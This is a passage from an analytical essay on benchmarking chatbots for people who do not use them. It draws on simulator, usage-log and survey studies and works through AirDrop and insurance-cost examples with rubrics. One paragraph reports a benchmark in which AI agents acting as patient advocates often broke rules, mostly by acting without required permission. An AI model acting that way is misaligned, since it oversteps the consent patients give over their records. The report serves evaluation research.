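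Training a simulated user on real conversations improves its predictions. Chang and colleagues trained one on the *ChatBench* conversations about 237 of the questions, then used the other 159 to test how well different methods predicted people's accuracy on each question.

| Method of prediction | Correlation for GPT-4o | Correlation for Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, replying freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
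| Simulated user without the training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Without the training, the simulated user predicted people's results less well than the model's own score did, so a tester would have done better to paste the question directly into the model. With the training, the simulated user was clearly more useful for GPT-4o but only slightly more useful for Llama, and it had been trained on the same kind of participants answering the same kind of questions.

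Later studies suggest that untrained simulators make tests too easy for chatbots. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks and found that the simulators were too cooperative and showed little of the frustration or ambiguity of real users. As a result, the tested systems succeeded more often with simulators than with people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users wrote longer messages with fewer grammatical errors and were more easily satisfied than real users. These differences are serious faults when a simulator stands in for a beginner, who may type a few words and give up.

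The errors are also larger for some groups than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer service tasks. The simulators were least reliable when standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. They made the chatbot look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones, so testers could not correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

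User simulators are improving quickly. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduces UserLM-2.0, a small model built to imitate users. In October 2026, 46.2% of its conversations kept to the task and sounded natural, compared with 14.1% for the best previously released simulator. A hundred such conversations cost 11 cents, compared with $205 using the general-purpose model GPT-5.6-Sol. More than half of UserLM-2.0's conversations still drift off task or sound unnatural, but they are cheap enough for a tester to discard.

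A simulator can sound natural and still make different mistakes from a non-adopter. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes how developers train the more realistic simulators on real conversations with chatbots. Most of those conversations come from adopters. To simulate non-adopters, a developer would first have to collect conversations between some of them and a chatbot, train the simulator on part of that set and check its predictions against the rest. The developer could then use the simulator to test new models between rounds of testing with real people.

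## Do non-adopters need different information?

A man who has never used a chatbot may wonder whether his pension will cover the rent. He might ask his daughter, phone the pension provider or search Google, while an adopter with the same question asks ChatGPT. If most non-adopters have the same questions as adopters, benchmark builders can find those questions in chat logs. Otherwise, they need to ask non-adopters directly. Zhou and colleagues' survey leaves both possibilities open. Non-adopters chose physical tasks and caregiving as important more often than adopters did, but the two groups did not differ significantly on obtaining information.

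The other evidence is less direct. Researchers have compared types of chatbot users, tracked what people ask as new users join, and compared chatbot use with the rest of daily life.

### Social class and chatbot use

Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025), in *The AI Gap*, surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in Britain and the United States through Prolific. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder of social standing. The researchers counted rungs 1 to 3 as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as upper. They also asked each person for the last ten prompts they had typed into a chatbot, and collected 6,482.

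Lower-class participants used chatbots less often than other participants. If people who rarely use chatbots have distinctive needs, lower-class participants' answers might therefore show signs of them.

Middle- and upper-class participants made more use of chatbots for work and study, and for tasks such as writing, summarising, programming and maths. Lower-class participants leaned towards entertainment, brainstorming, general chat and general knowledge. Bassignana and colleagues call these associations strong because their chi-square tests gave p-values below 0.001. But a large sample can produce a tiny p-value from a small difference. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one), allows for sample size:

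V = √(χ² / (N × (k − 1)))

Here N is the number of answers and k is the number of classes, which is three. The paper reports χ² and N, so V can be calculated.

| What the researchers compared across classes | χ² | N | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people use chatbots | 67.79 | 997 | 0.18 |
| Which tasks they use them for | 88.40 | 4,809 | 0.10 |
| The context, such as work or entertainment | 46.65 | 2,717 | 0.09 |

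The first association is modest. The other two are weak, and they are also approximate because participants could tick several answers, while the test assumes independent ones. Even so, a person's class is more strongly associated with how often they use a chatbot than with what they use it for.

The prompts themselves differed in length but in little else.

| Prompts | Lower class | Middle class | Upper class |
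|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| Average concreteness, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Share with a question word such as "what" or "how" | 46.6% | 43.5% | 45.4% |
| Share with a greeting or polite phrase | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.3% |

Lower-class participants wrote prompts 47% longer than upper-class participants did. Bassignana and colleagues suspect that upper-class people need fewer words because they have wider vocabularies, but when they measured vocabulary they found no significant difference between the classes. A few people who pasted in long documents could also have raised the lower-class average. The extra words might even help if they describe the person's situation, since participants in the Oxford medical trial often got poor answers after leaving out symptoms, but we can't tell from length alone whether they do.

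The concreteness scores come from volunteers' ratings of 40,000 English words. The gap between the lower and upper classes is 0.09, or about 2% of the scale, which is statistically significant but too small to notice when reading two prompts. The paper's abstract also reports that lower-class people more often say "hello" and "thank you" to chatbots, but that difference was not statistically significant.

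Bassignana and colleagues then trained a simple program to guess a writer's class from the words in a prompt. They scored it by macro-F1, which measures how well a program finds the members of each class without mislabelling the others, and gives all three classes equal weight. The program scored 39, compared with 25 for always guessing the largest class. But guessing at random in proportion to the size of each class would also beat that baseline, with a score of about 33, so the words in a prompt help only a little in identifying the writer's class.

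All three classes asked about translation, mental health, medical problems, writing and editing. Only the upper class had distinct groups of prompts about travel and about inclusivity. The differences within shared subjects were more informative. One lower-class participant asked about money by requesting "the best way to reduce my debt", while an upper-class participant asked "how long should I invest for?" Bassignana and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate a pattern and did not count how common it was.

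This evidence doesn't cover people who never use chatbots, because they have no prompts to donate. Frequent users probably supplied a disproportionate share of the prompts, since the researchers required at least five from people who used a chatbot every day or nearly every day. Some participants may also have asked a chatbot to invent prompts for them. Bassignana and colleagues expect class differences to be larger in the general population than on Prolific, which is plausible but untested.

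### What people ask ChatGPT

Zhou and colleagues' interviewees wanted help with pensions, insurance, immigration and health. Adopters ask about such things too, as records from ChatGPT show.

The largest published study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. A language model classified one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on personal accounts between May 2024 and June 2025, so no researcher read the messages. The sample excluded people who were under 18, were not logged in or had opted out of sharing their messages for training. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives newer figures, up to September 2026. Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) and Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) report the main ones.

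| Topic | July 2024 | Mid-2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | About 29% | About 29% | 28% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 21% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | About 20% |

The last column comes from the newer series, which gives 34% for writing in July 2024, so small differences between columns may come from a change of method. The apparent fall in information-seeking since 2025 may have the same cause, because Southern reports a smaller rise in the newer series than in the earlier one.

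Practical guidance differs from seeking information much as a personal question differs from a factual one. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a runner who asks for the Boston Marathon qualifying times, which are the same for everyone who asks, and another who asks for a training plan suited to their own fitness and goals. The training plan counts as practical guidance, which was the most common topic by 2026, so adopters also want answers that fit their circumstances. Programming, which dominates many benchmarks, made up only 4.2% of messages in the 2025 study.

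*State of the Prompt*, an independent study from Rutgers University, analyses 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American adults agreed to share between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the largest of 28 subjects, at 10.2% of conversations. Another 7.8% involved politics, government or law, and 53% of those concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 4.1% of all conversations, or roughly 140,000. The participants volunteered, so the percentages may not hold for all ChatGPT users, but chat logs clearly do include questions about bureaucracy.

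Broad categories can still hide differences. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a separate study also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. OpenAI's "practical guidance" category includes both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice. When the researchers let software group the conversations without preset categories, they found religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and health and wellness in India and Brazil. Practical guidance could likewise make up similar shares of adopters' and non-adopters' questions even if the two groups want guidance on different things.

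### What changed as more people joined

Many of today's chatbot users did not use chatbots two years ago. KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, a report on Pew's polling, puts chatbot use at 33% of American adults in 2024 and 49% in February 2026. On those figures, about a quarter of the people who had not used a chatbot in 2024 have started since (16 ÷ 67). That share is approximate because Pew Research Center (2026) changed the wording of its question between the two surveys.

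The newcomers also differed from the earliest users. Among ChatGPT users whose names suggest a gender, about 80% had typically masculine names in the first few months after its release, compared with 48% by June 2025.

Comparing the questions of early and late chatbot users can test whether late adopters need different information. If they do, the overall mix of questions should shift as they join, while earlier users' questions stay much the same.

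The overall mix did shift. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Newcomers could have caused this by themselves. Daily messages rose from 451 million to 2,627 million, and non-work messages from 238 million to 1,911 million, so 77% of the added messages had nothing to do with work:

(1,911 − 238) / (2,627 − 451) = 1,673 / 2,176 = 77%

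If early users had carried on exactly as before, newcomers sending 77% non-work messages would account for the whole change.

But early users also changed what they asked about. Chatterji and colleagues grouped messages by when the sender had signed up, and found that the non-work share among people who had joined by mid-2024 rose at almost the same rate as the share among all users. Later groups had a somewhat higher non-work share, which is consistent with slightly different needs, but most of the change came from existing users asking about more parts of their lives. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the work share of requests also fell in the newer OpenAI series, from 51.6% to 32.2%.

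Other data suggest that people ask chatbots more kinds of questions as they get used to them. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it is a running total, which can never fall. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses Shannon diversity, which can fall and is highest when a person's conversations are spread evenly over many topics. It rose steadily over time for the same participants, who also used ChatGPT more for health and mental health.

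These people presumably had health worries before they mentioned them to a chatbot, which fits the view that non-adopters have the same needs as adopters but meet them by other means. It also fits Zhou and colleagues' pilot sessions, where non-adopters struggled to imagine what ChatGPT could do for them. Better models probably also explain some of the change, since topics widened markedly after OpenAI released GPT-4o.

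Users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot followed a different pattern. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) groups them by the quarter of their first conversation and attributes the overall trends to later groups asking for different things, with no matching change within individuals. The two studies' results may differ because Chatterji and colleagues sampled messages, which gives more weight to heavy ChatGPT users, who may be the most likely to find new uses. People may also treat a chatbot attached to a search engine as a search engine and never try much else. The two findings at least show that newcomers do not always ask what everybody else asks.

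A more basic limit of the test is that people who started using chatbots in 2025 were probably the non-users most open to the idea, and the remaining non-users may differ from them. Age is the clearest example. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which uses the browsing records of American households, finds that younger households are more likely to have used ChatGPT and that the gap has grown. The cohort figures also separate only work from everything else, so they would look the same if newcomers asked about survivors' pensions and early users asked about holidays.

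How older people use chatbots hints at what non-adopters might ask. In an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), users aged 55 and over were less likely than younger ones to have a chatbot create content. Among ChatGPT users who gave their age, 16% of messages from those aged 66 and over concerned work, compared with about 23% from those under 26. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that the use of AI for health information has grown most among people aged 45 and over and among first-time users. If non-adopters used chatbots in the same way, they would request less writing and ask more about health, which is already the largest subject in the Rutgers data.

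### Comparing chatbot questions with daily life

Every source so far records what people type into a chatbot. ATLAS, Google's 2026 study of how people use Gemini and its search engine's AI Mode, compares users' non-work conversations with the American Time Use Survey, in which the US government asks people how they spent the previous day.

People mostly ask about what they spend their time on, with some large exceptions. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Data Compares Gemini & AI Mode Use Against Daily Life*, government paperwork, health, money, legal issues and shopping come up far more often than the time people spend on them would suggest, while eating, dressing, cleaning and watching television come up far less. The data cover two weeks. Google's *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy* reports that 40.1% of conversations about government and civic life concern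 licences, fines, fees and taxes, and 15.4% concern social services.

Google's users spend plenty of time cleaning but seldom ask about it. If non-adopters are similar, the physical tasks they considered important in Zhou and colleagues' survey may not prompt many questions. But non-adopters may differ, because someone who cleans houses for a living could have questions about chemicals, injuries or unpaid wages that an office worker cleaning at home does not.

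The time people spend on an activity is a poor measure of how much information they need for it, though. Twenty minutes on a tax form may raise more questions than three hours of television. The mismatch Google found could therefore appear even if chatbot users asked the same questions everyone else has.

Questions put to benefits helplines, advice offices and library desks would make a better comparison, because some come from people who have never used a chatbot. But a benefits helpline receives questions about benefits, whatever else its callers are worried about. Many people also call only after a website or a relative has failed to help, which would partly explain a high share of complicated cases.

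### Similar subjects, different circumstances

The evidence suggests that non-adopters need information on much the same broad subjects as adopters but get it elsewhere. Both groups have trouble with health, money and official paperwork, and many adopters already ask chatbots about them. The class comparison does not suggest a large difference in wording either, apart from length, although people who have never typed a prompt might word their first one quite differently.

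Personal circumstances are a more likely source of difference. Two people can ask in nearly the same words whether they will have enough to retire on, yet need different answers. A 30-year-old office worker may need to know how much to save each month. A retired teacher may need to know whether a part-time job would reduce her pension, which depends on her scheme, her age and her earnings. Both questions would fall under money or practical guidance in the studies above.

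Cases like the teacher's are probably rarer in chat logs than in the population, so a random sample of logs will include few questions from widows about pension letters. In the 2025 study, people aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages from adults who gave their age, and tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of messages. Most Americans aged 65 and over never use chatbots.

Even if only one in a hundred of the Rutgers conversations about taxes, benefits, papers and legal matters came from people over 65, that would still be about 1,400 conversations. A benchmark builder with access to logs of that size could search for cases from older people and include them in proportion to that group's share of the population, without interviewing anybody.

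The builder could not learn from the logs how older people who avoid chatbots differ from those who use them. Someone who types her pension question into ChatGPT has already decided that a chatbot might help, and probably has some idea of what to tell it. A woman of the same age who takes a letter from the pension office to her local library may not know which figure in it matters, or even that it concerns her pension. Interviews with people like her could uncover facts and misunderstandings that a search of the logs would miss, even though the logs already include questions about pensions.

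## How re-grounding changes a question: jargon and insurance

"What is AirDrop?" and "What is a deductible?" are factoid questions that a one-sentence definition can answer. Re-grounding ties each to a particular person's need. Zhou and colleagues suggested AirDrop and insurance as subjects for this, but the detailed questions, rubrics and scores below are invented examples.

### Sending a photo from an Android phone

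AirDrop is Apple's feature for sending files wirelessly between nearby Apple devices. That sentence would earn full marks on a benchmark that asks only what AirDrop is. Suppose instead that a woman types this to a chatbot: "My granddaughter is here and wants me to AirDrop her a photo. She has an iPhone and I have a Samsung Galaxy A56. What does she mean, and how do I do it?"

Samsung phones run Google's Android system, and no Android phone could use AirDrop until November 2025. Google then made Quick Share, the Android equivalent, work with AirDrop, at first only on its own Pixel 10 phones. MacRumors' *Google Expands AirDrop Support to More Android Phones* (2026) listed compatible phones from seven brands in June. Keverenge's *Here's every Android phone and tablet that supports AirDrop via Quick Share* (2026) listed 12 brands by December. The Galaxy A56 is on the December list but not the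 June one, so the correct reply to her changed between those months. The reply also depends on the exact model, because many are still missing. The Pixel 8a is on the list, for example, but the Pixel 8 is not.

A good answer needs to cover three things.

- **What the word means.** Her granddaughter wants her to send the photo straight from one phone to the other, without using email or a text message.
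- **Whether it works on this phone.** It does. The granddaughter sets AirDrop on her iPhone to "Everyone for 10 Minutes". The grandmother turns on "Share with Apple devices" in her Quick Share settings, opens the photo, taps Share and then Quick Share, and picks the iPhone. The granddaughter then accepts the photo.
- **Another way to send it.** If the iPhone doesn't appear, the grandmother can tap "Use QR code" and have her granddaughter point the iPhone's camera at the square pattern on the screen. This opens a web page with the photo. Google's *Use Quick Share on your Android device* explains that both phones need an internet connection for this and that the photo stays available for 24 hours.

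A tester can turn these needs into a rubric, a list of criteria for grading a free-form answer. The last column shows how this reply scores: "AirDrop is Apple's proprietary file-sharing feature. It uses Bluetooth and Wi-Fi to transfer files between nearby iPhones, iPads and Macs."

| Criterion | Points available | Score for this reply |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that AirDropping a photo means sending it directly to a nearby device | 2 | 1 |
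| Uses words the person is likely to know | 1 | 0 |
| Confirms that a Galaxy A56 can do this | 3 | 0 |
| Gives the steps on both phones | 2 | 0 |
| Offers another way to send the photo | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **1** |

Everything in the reply is true, so a grader who checked only for errors wouldn't mark it down. But the reply mentions only Apple devices, so the grandmother would probably conclude that her phone can't do what her granddaughter asked.

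The scoring is debatable, because a reply that ignored AirDrop and told her to attach the photo to a text message would score about 3 out of 10, although it would solve her problem in a minute. A tester could instead give the reply to someone with the same phone and see whether the photo arrived. That would be a fairer test of usefulness, but it would not show whether she now knows what AirDrop means.

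If the grandmother mentions only "an Android phone", the chatbot should start with the QR code, which works whether or not her phone supports AirDrop, and then explain how to check for AirDrop, which is quicker. This would be better than asking which model she has, because she may not know. The reply should not suggest Tap to share, a similar feature that works only between certain Android phones.

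### Accurate explanations for lay readers

Medical explanations offer some evidence on whether chatbots can put unfamiliar terms into plain language. *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education* tested five chatbots on 30 common questions about pectus excavatum, a sunken breastbone, in children. The questions were in Simplified Chinese, and surgeons from three institutions rated the answers.

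All five chatbots averaged more than 4.9 out of 6 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Claude scored highest for accuracy (5.39) and completeness (5.22), and DeepSeek scored highest for relevance (5.42). Qwen's answers were the hardest to read. Someone who chose a chatbot by accuracy alone could therefore miss the one with the most relevant answers, although the differences between the leading models were small.

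These results suggest that current chatbots can explain a well-known condition accurately. They provide less evidence about whether the explanations suit the listener, because surgeons rated the content and a formula estimated its reading difficulty. A parent could still misunderstand an answer that does well on both. The chatbots also answered general questions that many families ask, so they did not have to apply their explanations to a particular child. With a question about AirDrop, by contrast, they would have to apply the term's meaning to a particular phone.

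### What will the scan cost?

In American health insurance, a deductible is the amount a person pays for covered care before the insurer starts to pay, usually counted over a year. Someone who asks "What will my scan cost me?" needs that definition and several others. The US government's *Glossary of Health Coverage and Medical Terms* defines all the terms in this table, and the last column gives made-up details for one patient.

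| Term | Meaning | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed amount | The highest price the plan accepts for a covered service | $2,000 |
| Deductible | What the patient pays before the plan starts to pay | $1,500, of which the patient has paid $900 |
| Coinsurance | The patient's percentage of the allowed amount after meeting the deductible | 20% |
| Network | The clinics, doctors and suppliers that have a contract with the insurer | The clinic is in it |
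| Prior authorisation | The insurer's decision, before treatment, that a service is medically necessary | The insurer has given it |

The calculation has three steps.

1. The patient still has $1,500 − $900 = $600 of the deductible to pay.
2. That leaves $2,000 − $600 = $1,400 of the allowed amount. The patient pays 20% of it, or $280.
3. The total is $600 + $280 = $880, and the plan pays the other $1,120.

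More generally, if A is the allowed amount, r is what remains of the deductible and c is the coinsurance rate, the patient pays

r + c(A − r)

as long as A is at least r. If the scan costs less than the remaining deductible, the patient pays for all of it. The formula also assumes that the patient is not close to the plan's out-of-pocket limit, which caps what they can owe for covered care in a year.

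Wrong answers to this question can be informative, because several of them point to a particular mistake.

| Answer | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| $400 | Taking 20% of $2,000 and ignoring the deductible |
| $1,000 | Adding the remaining $600 to 20% of the full $2,000 |
| $1,600 | Forgetting the $900 that the patient has already paid |

A model that makes any of these mistakes might still define "deductible" correctly. The patient wants to know whether they can afford the scan, and the definition is only a small part of the answer.

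### When the patient leaves something out

Now suppose the patient gives the same figures but doesn't mention whether the clinic is in the network or whether the insurer has approved the scan. Say that the clinic's own price is $3,000. A clinic in the network may not bill the patient for the $1,000 above the allowed amount, but one outside it may, a practice called balance billing. Coinsurance is usually higher outside the network too, and 40% is the glossary's example. If the same deductible applied, the patient would pay

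$600 + 0.4 × $1,400 + $1,000 = $2,160

Prior authorisation could matter even more. If the plan requires it and refuses to pay without it, the clinic could bill the patient the full price.

| Situation | What the patient could pay |
|---|---|
| In the network and approved | $880 |
| Outside the network and approved | $2,160 |
| The plan refuses to pay because nobody obtained approval | Up to $3,000 |

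The chatbot should ask whether the clinic is in the plan's network and whether the insurer has approved the scan. It can add that the patient will pay $880 if both answers are yes. Unlike in the QR code example, no single answer is safe in every case. A patient who hears only "$880" might book the scan and receive a bill more than $2,000 higher.

This rubric compares that figure alone with a fuller reply that includes both questions, gives $880 as a conditional estimate, and tells the patient to confirm it with the insurer before the scan.

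| Criterion | Points available | "It will cost you $880" | Fuller reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the clinic is in the network | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Asks about prior authorisation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Calculates $880 correctly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Makes clear that $880 depends on both answers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tells the patient to check with the insurer first | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **10** | **2** | **10** |

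"It will cost you $880" would have been a good reply to the patient who supplied all the facts. A benchmark builder therefore has to change the rubric for each version of the question that changes the facts.

Real patients may leave out much more. Someone who types only "What will my scan cost me?" gives none of the figures. Replying with seven questions might drive a beginner away. The chatbot could first ask for the plan's Summary of Benefits and Coverage, a standard document that gives the deductible and coinsurance. The patient would still have to find out how much of the deductible they have already paid.

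### What each change measures

Each rewriting of a definition question adds something that a model has to do.

| Question | What it adds to the test |
|---|---|
| "What is a deductible?" | Nothing beyond recalling a definition |
| "I've never had insurance before. What does it mean that I haven't met my deductible?" | Fitting the explanation to the listener |
| "What will my scan cost me?", with every fact supplied | Using personal facts and doing the arithmetic |
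| The same question without the network or approval | Noticing which facts are missing |
| "My insurer won't pay for my scan and I have to appeal by Friday. What should I do?" | Knowing when to refer the person to someone who can act |

If a tester uses only the last version and a model fails, the result does not show why. Asking all five makes the weakness easier to find. For example, a model might get 98% of the fully specified cost questions right but ask for a missing network status only 40% of the time. That model can do the calculation but often doesn't recognise when it has too little information.

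A longer question is also harder because it contains more opportunities for error. Suppose an answer requires five abilities, and a model succeeds at each one 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the model gets the whole answer right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). A low score on re-grounded questions could therefore come from their length, in which case an adopter's question with as many steps would be equally hard.

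Testers can avoid some of this confusion by changing one feature at a time. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) did so with medical multiple-choice questions. The researchers used a language model to rewrite each case as a patient might tell it, then checked that the clinical facts had stayed the same. Clinical language models were less accurate on the rewritten cases. Because the facts and answer options did not change, the patient-style wording is the most likely cause. However, real patients may describe their illnesses differently from the way the language model did.

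### Finding the facts is harder than using them

Tests of how well AI models help with insurance suggest that recent models have more trouble discovering what a case requires than doing it. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulates 47 real cases from patient advocates, who help people get care that a clinician has recommended. In one case, a patient who has both Medicare and Medicaid, two US government health programmes, needs a new walker. The advocate has to find out which programme will pay, get a prescription and order the walker.

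In the simulations, a model acts as the advocate. It contacts insurers, clinics and suppliers, which each hold some of the information it needs. It must get the patient's permission before sharing records and rely only on facts it has confirmed. Fourteen models attempted each case three times, for 1,974 attempts in total.

The models achieved everything the patient needed in 46.7% of attempts, but they broke a rule in 28% of those successes, most often by acting without a required permission. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes in 81.6% of its attempts, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5% of them. A benchmark that checked only whether the patient got the walker would count the rule-breaking attempts as successes.

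Vasudevan and colleagues then gave two of the models a verified route through each case. The share of attempts with no failures rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. If the same holds for questions about costs, supplying every fact removes most of the difficulty, and the version that omits the network status is the more useful test.

The comparison with a cost question is loose, however, because a model in *BABA-Bench* might have to take dozens of steps and deal with several organisations to finish a case, whereas a patient asking about a scan may need only two follow-up questions. The other parties in the simulations are software. All three researchers are affiliated with Baba, the company the benchmark is named after.

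*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) similarly separates medical from administrative knowledge. It had models write letters asking insurers to approve treatment, and gave them the patient's diagnosis, treatment history and insurer, but not the insurer's reasons for refusing such requests. The 135 letters were strong on clinical content but weak on administrative content. The models were writing for doctors, who can spot an omission more easily than patients can.

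### Predicting insurance appeals

When an American insurer refuses to pay for care, the patient can often appeal to an independent reviewer. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) presents a collection of 8,311 documents about coverage, including laws, official guidance and appeal decisions, and a test built from past appeals in New York and California. In the test, a program reads a short description of a case and predicts whether the reviewer will uphold the refusal or overturn at least part of it. It can also answer that the description is insufficient.

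| Program | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, shown two examples | 53.2% | 40 |
| LegalBERT, trained on the task | 70.7% | 70 |
| DistilBERT, trained on the task | 73.3% | 73 |
| ClinicalBERT, trained on the task | 74.0% | 72 |

Of the 9,745 cases in the test, 5,177 were labelled "upheld". Always answering "upheld" would therefore have been right in 53.1% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did almost no better. It is a small model from 2024, and the other three were trained on tens of thousands of similar cases, so the result is weak evidence of how a leading chatbot of 2026 would do.

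The test is also a weak measure of whether a program notices missing facts. Only 175 descriptions, or 1.8%, were labeled "insufficient", so a program that never chose that label would lose less than two percentage points of accuracy. Its macro-F1 would fall more because that score gives each of the three answers equal weight. But the labels are uncertain. Gartner annotated 1,000 cases by hand, trained software on them to label about 74,000, and has not yet measured whether other annotators would agree.

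Predicting a reviewer's decision is different from explaining what a policy covers. Past decisions may have been unfair, and Gartner warns against treating a prediction as a judgement of what the patient deserves. The collection lacks commercial insurance contracts, which often determine what a privately insured patient pays for a scan.

### Reading the policy and the person

*A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on whether life insurance contracts covered various scenarios. Both often misjudged which contracts a scenario applied to. One scenario involved a loan on a policy that insures two people together. Only one contract was of that type, but the models cited phrases such as "term life insurance" from other contracts.

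The study suggests that the models had found the relevant text but reasoned about it differently from the benchmark. Some of these errors may matter little to a customer. For example, in another scenario, someone wants to borrow against a policy that has no clause on loans, and the correct label is "not applicable". A model that answered "not covered" would be wrong on the benchmark, but the customer would still learn that the contract gives them no right to a loan.

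Missing a personal fact is more harmful. Kiplinger's *Google's AI Overview Is Wrong About Life Insurance 57% of the Time* reports that Choice Mutual, an insurance agency, had experts review the AI-written summaries that appear with Google's search results. The review found errors in 57% of the summaries about life insurance and 13% of those about Medicare. For a search about cover for people over 85, the summary failed to account for age, the only personal fact in the query, and recommended a real type of policy that insurers do not offer at that age.

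An insurance agency has a commercial interest in showing that automated advice is unreliable, and the error rates depend on which searches it chose. The summaries are still relevant to people who never open a chatbot, because a Google search can give them an AI-written answer.

*Can AI help you shop for health insurance*, an informal test by a broker, gives another example of a personal fact that changes the answer. A single person in Colorado earning $21,000 in 2026 cannot get a subsidy to buy insurance because they qualify for Medicaid instead. An AI tool got this wrong by applying the general rule that people on low incomes get help with their premiums. The rule is sensible, but it fails for people whose income is low enough for Medicaid.

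### Less certain answers and graders who disagree

Re-grounded questions are harder to mark than definitions, partly because experts may not know the answers. Faegre Drinker's *Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs* (2025) describes a study in which researchers posing as customers questioned Medicare counsellors. In 184 completed conversations, the counsellors did worst when asked whether a particular clinician was in a plan's network, answering accurately only 26.1% of the time.

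Network status was one of the two facts missing from the scan question, and this result complicates the advice to refer a patient elsewhere. A rubric that rewards any referral would give points for sending the patient to someone who is likely to be wrong. The rubric should specify who can confirm the fact, in this case the insurer. A chatbot that answered such questions correctly half the time would be unreliable, but more accurate than the counsellors in the study.

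People can also disagree about what an insurance policy covers when they have its full text. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) used short insurance stories that other researchers had written to study ordinary people's judgements. One policy covers damage to a car and to accessories "while in or on the car". People might disagree, for example, about whether this covers a roof rack damaged while its owner is lifting it off the car. Participants decided whether a claim was covered, then estimated how many people out of 100 would agree with them. The study compared models' answers with people's and concluded that training on large amounts of text does not sufficiently prepare models for this kind of interpretation.

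Such disagreement limits how well any model can score. Suppose 70% of people think a claim is covered and 30% think it isn't. If one randomly chosen person marks each answer, a model that always gives the majority's view will be marked right only 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen graders will agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases.

Benchmark builders can allow for this by accepting uncertainty as an answer. LegalBench, a large set of tests of legal reasoning, does so in its task on insurance policies. Lay people's votes determine the correct answer to each question, and one possible answer is that the policy is ambiguous. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a language model from Thomson Reuters, gives LegalBench scores of 76.8% to 84.3% for ten large models, but these are overall scores that cover many legal tasks besides insurance.

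A useful reply must do more than label the wording "ambiguous". Someone with a damaged roof rack also needs to know whether to file the claim anyway, what evidence to keep and whom to ask if the insurer refuses. Graders may disagree about that advice even if they agree that the wording is unclear.

### Answers that go out of date

The photo question would fail SimpleQA's rule that every question must have one indisputable answer that never changes. A benchmark builder who used the June list of phones would have recorded that the Galaxy A56 did not support AirDrop. By December, the benchmark would penalize models for the correct answer and reward them for relying on old information. Official sources can also be out of date. One version of Google's help page excludes the Pixel 9a, which was already on the June list.

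Insurance rules change on a more predictable schedule. The person in Colorado earning $21,000 qualifies for Medicaid because the 2026 income limit for a single person in most of the United States is $22,024. The limit depends on the official poverty level, which the government updates every year, so an answer about an income near the limit may be wrong after the next update.

If 10% of a benchmark's correct answers change every six months and nobody updates the answer key, 19% (1 − 0.9²) will have changed at least once after a year. A model with perfect, current information could then score as low as 81%.

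Putting a date on each question and rechecking the answers would solve this, but someone has to pay for that work. It takes less work to put the changeable facts into the question. The $880 answer will stay correct because the question supplies the allowed amount, the deductible and the coinsurance. A tester could likewise include the current list of compatible phones with the photo question. The answer would then stay the same, but the question would no longer test whether a model can identify the need for the list or find it.

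## Do models do worse on everyday and personal questions?

Nobody appears to have published a test of AI models on questions collected from people who don't use chatbots. The nearest studies use questions that existing users typed into chatbots, questions that a language model wrote from government web pages, and health questions from young Indians who regularly use chatbots. Other studies keep an exam question the same and change the description of the person asking it.

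A low score in such a study points to a capability gap only if the model does better on equally hard questions that testers mark in the same way. Otherwise, the score may come from questions that take more steps to answer, as many re-grounded questions do, or from stricter marking.

### Real questions, but little measurement of accuracy

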